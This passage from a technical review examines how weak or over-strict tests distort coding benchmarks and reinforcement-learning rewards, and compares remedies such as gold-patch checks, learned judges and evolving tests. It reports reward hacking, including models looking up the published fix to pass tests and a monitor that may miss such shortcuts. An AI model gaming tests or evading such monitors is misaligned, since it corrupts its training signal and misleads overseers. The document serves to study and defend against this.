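This conclusion is less reassuring than Zhang's, perhaps partly because the two studies trained on different tasks. Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose tests they had managed to strengthen, whereas fewer than a third of Zhang's training tasks were leaky. A typical training collection would contain more tasks with sound tests than Liu's did, which should reduce the harm.

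Another feature of the experiment could have made the difference look too small. In SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, which supplied most of the tasks, the reward depends only on tests named on two fixed lists. New tests outside those lists had no effect on the reward, so for some tasks the added tests may not have made grading any stricter. Liu and colleagues also warn against comparing the two reward curves directly, because each reflects both what the model learned and how strict its tests were.

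Zhang and colleagues, who did not run the MBPP experiment, measured how repairing SWE-Gym tasks affects the training of a 9-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three seeds for each. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. But the audited set did not include the tests that the researchers had written to catch false passes, so the gain probably comes from other repairs, such as those to tests that had rejected valid fixes.

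## Strengthening tests without rejecting correct code

Adding tests reduces false passes, but each new test can also reject correct code that differs from the gold patch. A patch has to pass every test, so an extra test can lower but never raise the share of wrong patches that pass (f) and the share of correct patches that pass (s). If each of 20 new tests rejects a different 1% of correct patches, together they reject 20%.

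Whether new tests make grading more accurate depends partly on how often the model is right. In the earlier example of a model that is right 60% of the time, 570 correct patches and 120 wrong ones pass out of 1,000. Suppose new tests reject half of those wrong patches and 5% of those correct ones. They remove 60 false passes and add about 29 false rejections, so grading improves. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 855 correct patches and 30 wrong ones pass. The same new tests then remove 15 false passes and add about 43 false rejections, so grading gets worse. As models improve, new tests have to reject a smaller share of correct patches to be worth adding.

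### Rajan's repair experiment

Rajan tried to repair weak tests automatically. He selected 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified using a score based partly on the earlier attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests meant to reject the attack patches. An AI judge then read each test and voted three times on whether it would reject the attack patch it targeted. According to the judge, the new tests fixed 10 of the 11 tasks.

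Rajan then ran eight of these tests. One worked, six were faulty and one was borderline. Rajan added a check that runs each new test on the gold patch and discards the test if the gold patch fails. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. Applying this check to the original results reduced the number of fixed tasks from 10 to 3. When the test writer could try again after a failure, the number rose to 9.

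But the figure of 9 still depended on the judge's opinion that the surviving tests would reject the attack patches. For the November version, Rajan also ran each test on the attack patch it was meant to reject. Of seven hackable tasks that the judge had reported as fixed, only one was. Among tests that had survived the gold-patch check, there were 42 cases where the judge said the test would reject its attack patch and running the test could settle the question. The judge was wrong in 16 of them. Without the gold-patch check, it was wrong in 14 of 19 such cases.

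The 61.9% does not measure how often strengthened tests reject correct patches, because the check removes these tests before anyone uses them. Many of them may also have been broken rather than too strict. Rajan cites research in which mechanical errors caused most failures of tests written to reproduce bugs. A broken test that fails on every patch would look successful if it were run only on the wrong patch. Two faults in Rajan's software also affected the June repair runs, and Rajan now recommends counting a skipped or crashed check as a failure.

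Repairs worked much better when Rajan accepted only tests that passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong patch. In the SWE-smith training data, this produced a verified test for 290 of 324 wrong patches. For the rest, the test writer found no test that met both conditions.

### Why passing on the gold patch is not enough

A test that the gold patch fails is unusable, but a test that it passes may still reject other correct solutions. In one of the 53 over-strict cases in *SWE-ABS*, the test enforced a 42-character limit taken from the gold patch, so the gold patch passed.

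For example, the extra test for the Django password task supplies a numeric password and requires the patch to convert it to text. A patch might instead stop with an error message telling the user to put the password in quotation marks. The ticket doesn't rule this out, but the test would reject the patch.

The gold patch is also only one solution. If n independent correct solutions all pass a test, the 95% upper limit on the share of correct solutions that it rejects is:

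1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With one solution, the limit is 95%, so the check provides almost no information about other solutions. The limit falls to 31% with eight solutions and 10% with 30, and reaching 5% takes 59. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the reverse problem, to put an upper limit on the share of wrong patches that a test might miss. The formula requires a random sample of solutions that had no influence on the test. The gold patch often fails this condition, because the test writer has usually seen it.

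On eight DeepSWE tasks, Rajan's new tests rejected all 12 patches that an AI review had confirmed as wrong. When Rajan ran these tests on all 437 leaderboard patches that had passed the same tasks, they rejected another 19, which nobody had reviewed. Those 19 could be further false passes or correct patches that the new tests wrongly reject.

### Four remedies

Benchmark and environment maintainers can do more than check tests on the gold patch, but each remedy has its own requirements and risks.

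| Remedy | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Check new tests on several correct solutions | Independent solutions known to be correct | Rejecting an approach that none of them uses |
| Drop tasks with weak tests | A reliable way to find them | Losing useful tasks and keeping undetected weak ones |
| Add a learned judge to the tests | A judge that is accurate on new attempts | Repeating the tests' errors or adding new ones |
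| Renew the tests as models improve | New solutions and trusted expected results | Rejecting correct code when the expected result is wrong |

#### Several correct solutions

The first remedy works well for contest problems because people have already submitted many correct programs. HardTestGen, for example, compares the outputs of up to eight of them. Repository tasks usually have only the gold patch, so maintainers have to collect other solutions and judge them.

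Patches that passed the original tests are an obvious source of correct patches, but some of them are wrong, and they don't include the correct patches that the original tests rejected, which may be the most unusual solutions. Maintainers should include some failed patches that a reviewer has judged correct. Patches from different models help too, although the models may all choose the same approach. A reviewer can also check the new tests for requirements that the task doesn't state. Aggarwal and Hu used two AI judges to do this for existing tests.

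#### Dropping tasks

Dropping a task avoids the need to write a better test for it, but doesn't make the remaining tests stricter. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team describes an AI agent that filters tasks before reinforcement learning. The agent explores the codebase, runs commands, and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The version that could see the gold patch took an average of 27 turns per task.

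The Qwen Team compared the agent's judgments with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases the agent finds with the share of its findings that are right. The agent scored 91% on clarity and 81% on whether the tests matched the instructions, which is harder to judge because the agent has to work out what behaviour the tests check. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. Because the filter targets both kinds of error, this gain doesn't show how much harm the false passes had done.

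Maintainers shouldn't filter tasks by pass rate alone. The Qwen Team found that tasks no attempt had solved were more often faulty, but dropping only those would mainly remove strict tests and keep the weak ones. Dropping every task known to accept a wrong patch could also shrink the collection considerably. In *Arctic-SWE*, it would have removed 30% of the tasks examined. The remaining tasks would probably be harder, since Rajan's results suggest that many of the tasks that accept wrong patches are easy.

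#### A learned judge

A learned judge is a model trained to estimate, without running the code, whether an attempt is correct. Jain and colleagues combined one with a model that writes and runs tests, and used this "hybrid verifier" to choose among several attempts at each task. They found that the two parts had complementary strengths. Their system resolved 51% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.4% when its model made a single attempt.

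*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) added a learned judge to the training reward, which scores each attempt between 0 and 1. An attempt that passes the tests receives 1 plus this score, one that fails receives only the score, and an unfinished one receives the score minus 0.5. An incorrect patch that passes the tests therefore still receives at least as much reward as any correct patch that fails them, but it can receive less than a correct patch that passes.

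The earlier group of eight rollouts had two correct passes, two false passes and four failures. If the judge scores these 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, the rewards are 1.9, 1.2 and 0.1. GRPO then gives the correct passes an advantage of +1.40 and the false passes +0.49, whereas both would get +1 with tests alone. The judge can also help when all eight rollouts pass, because false passes score below the group's average and become less likely. But if every passing rollout in a group is wrong, the update still reinforces at least one of them.

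With this combined reward, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained with tests alone. The gain may come from the extra information in a score between 0 and 1, compared with a pass or fail, rather than from fewer false passes. Shum and colleagues suggest that this information made training faster. They also trained the judge on attempts labelled by tests, so it may have learned to approve wrong patches that pass the tests. The final scores can't show whether it did, because they come from the benchmark's original tests.

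A poor judge can seriously damage training. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The second was worse at separating correct attempts from wrong ones overall, and its scores were less reliable as probabilities. Training went smoothly with the first judge but eventually collapsed with the second. In a later comparison, a model trained with a poorly calibrated judge scored 21.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 33.3% for a model trained with tests alone. Maintainers therefore need to check a judge on the full range of attempts a model might make.

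### Renewing tests as models improve

Fixed tests can become less useful during training as a model learns which mistakes they miss. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built contest-style tests in rounds, using the failures of existing solutions to decide what to test next. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the first tests and new versions of the problems. The researchers collected 64 programs for each problem, eight from each of eight models, and ran them on the current tests.

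In each round, a test-writing model saw five of the programs and their results. In one method, these included strong programs and programs whose results differed, and the model's task was to write tests for cases the current tests had missed. In the other, the programs had nearly identical results, and the task was to write tests that at least one program would pass and at least one would fail.

After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had risen from 10.76 to 35.04, and the share of programs that passed had fallen from 43.80% to 31.22%. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate alone doesn't show that the tests are better. As evidence of improvement, they report that a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6 on other benchmarks when trained with the original tests and 49.0 when trained with the tests from the third round. The later rounds also had more problems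 (21,642 compared with 18,803), which may account for some of the gain.

Ruan and colleagues also can't guarantee that the expected results are right. They remove any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, because such a test is probably wrong. With 64 programs, that means removing any test that six or fewer pass. If only five programs solve a hard problem, the filter removes a perfect test that accepts just those five. It can also keep a faulty test that agrees with a common mistake. The filter can therefore lead to accepting incorrect code or rejecting correct code, especially on hard problems.

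*ACE* (2026) uses a looser rule and removes a test only if every candidate program fails it. The rule keeps a correct test as long as one candidate solves the problem, but it also keeps a wrong test that any candidate happens to pass.

*EvolveCoder* changes its tests between rounds but keeps the same 64 programs. *Code-A1* (2026) goes further by training two models against each other, one to write code and one to write tests. The test-writing model gets a higher reward when the code fails. Using separate models removes the incentive a single model would have to write easy tests for its own code. But rewarding failure creates an incentive to write tests that reject correct code, so this method needs an independent check on the tests.

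#### Rewarding tests for both kinds of accuracy

Mohsin and colleagues trained one model to write both patches and tests. During training, their software created faulty versions of the model's current patches, so the mistakes that the tests had to catch changed as the model did. A test scored higher the more of these mistakes it caught. It lost 0.5 points for accepting a wrong patch and 0.25 for rejecting a correct one.

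They then evaluated the model's tests on a fixed set of correct and wrong patches. After reinforcement learning, the tests rejected 87.4% of wrong patches, up from 73.0%, and accepted 80% of correct ones, up from 72%. Better test writing can reduce both errors at once. In a further experiment, they also penalised individual test checks that rejected correct alternatives. The share of correct alternatives accepted rose from 78% to 84%, with no loss in the model's ability to fix issues.

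These tests are still too inaccurate to grade a benchmark on their own. They rejected a fifth of the correct patches, and only 41.7% of the patches they accepted were correct, probably because most patches in the collection were wrong. They caught 91% of errors of a familiar type but only 74% of natural errors from other models. Mohsin and colleagues used the benchmark's tests to decide which patches were correct, so some patches counted as correct may be false passes.

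#### What fell from 28.57% to 0.56%

*The Verification Horizon* reports that the rate of "hacked resolved" attempts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. These attempts pass the tests but also trigger a monitor for suspicious behaviour, such as searching for the original pull request or opening the published fix. The rate therefore mainly measures the use of leaked answers and other shortcuts, and gives little information about how often weak tests accept honest mistakes.

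The Qwen Team trained one model without the monitor and another with a penalty for the behaviour it detected. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts in recent attempts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor. The share of attempts that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Including the hacked passes, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a benchmark based only on test results would have ranked the model trained with the penalty lower.

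The same monitor provided both the training penalty and the final measurement, so some of the measured fall could come from shortcuts that the monitor misses. The monitor can also wrongly flag legitimate research. An independent review of both flagged and unflagged attempts would make the result more convincing.

### Costs and what to publish

Running the checks is cheap compared with having people repair tasks. Rajan's repair run with the gold-patch check cost $3.60 in model API fees, compared with $5.57 without it, even though the run with the check produced more tests. The check probably saved money by discarding faulty tests before the judge read them. Comparing 873 SWE-smith patches with their gold patches cost $45.88, or about 5 cents each. These amounts exclude computing and Rajan's time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 tasks, or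 about 50 minutes per task.

Even a careful repair can miss known kinds of error. Rajan reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed problems in about 30% of the tasks in version 2.0 but fixed none of the four wrong passes that Rajan found in that version. Maintainers should therefore expect to repeat their audits and number each version of the tests, so that readers don't compare scores from different versions.

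*Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends judging strengthened tests both by the wrong patches they catch and by the valid alternatives they keep. To make this possible, a maintainer should publish two sets of counts:

- For false passes, how many wrong patches the maintainer tried, who or what wrote them, and how many passed.
- For false rejections, how many correct solutions other than the gold patch the maintainer tried, how reviewers established that they were correct, and how many failed.

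Both sets should include results for each task and list undecided patches separately. Rajan also recommends naming the model that wrote any attack patches and repeating the attack. The maintainer of a training environment should also list the tasks the filter removed and publish a reviewed sample of rewarded patches. Releasing the patches and test logs would let others check the judgments, but public solutions can leak into later models' training data.
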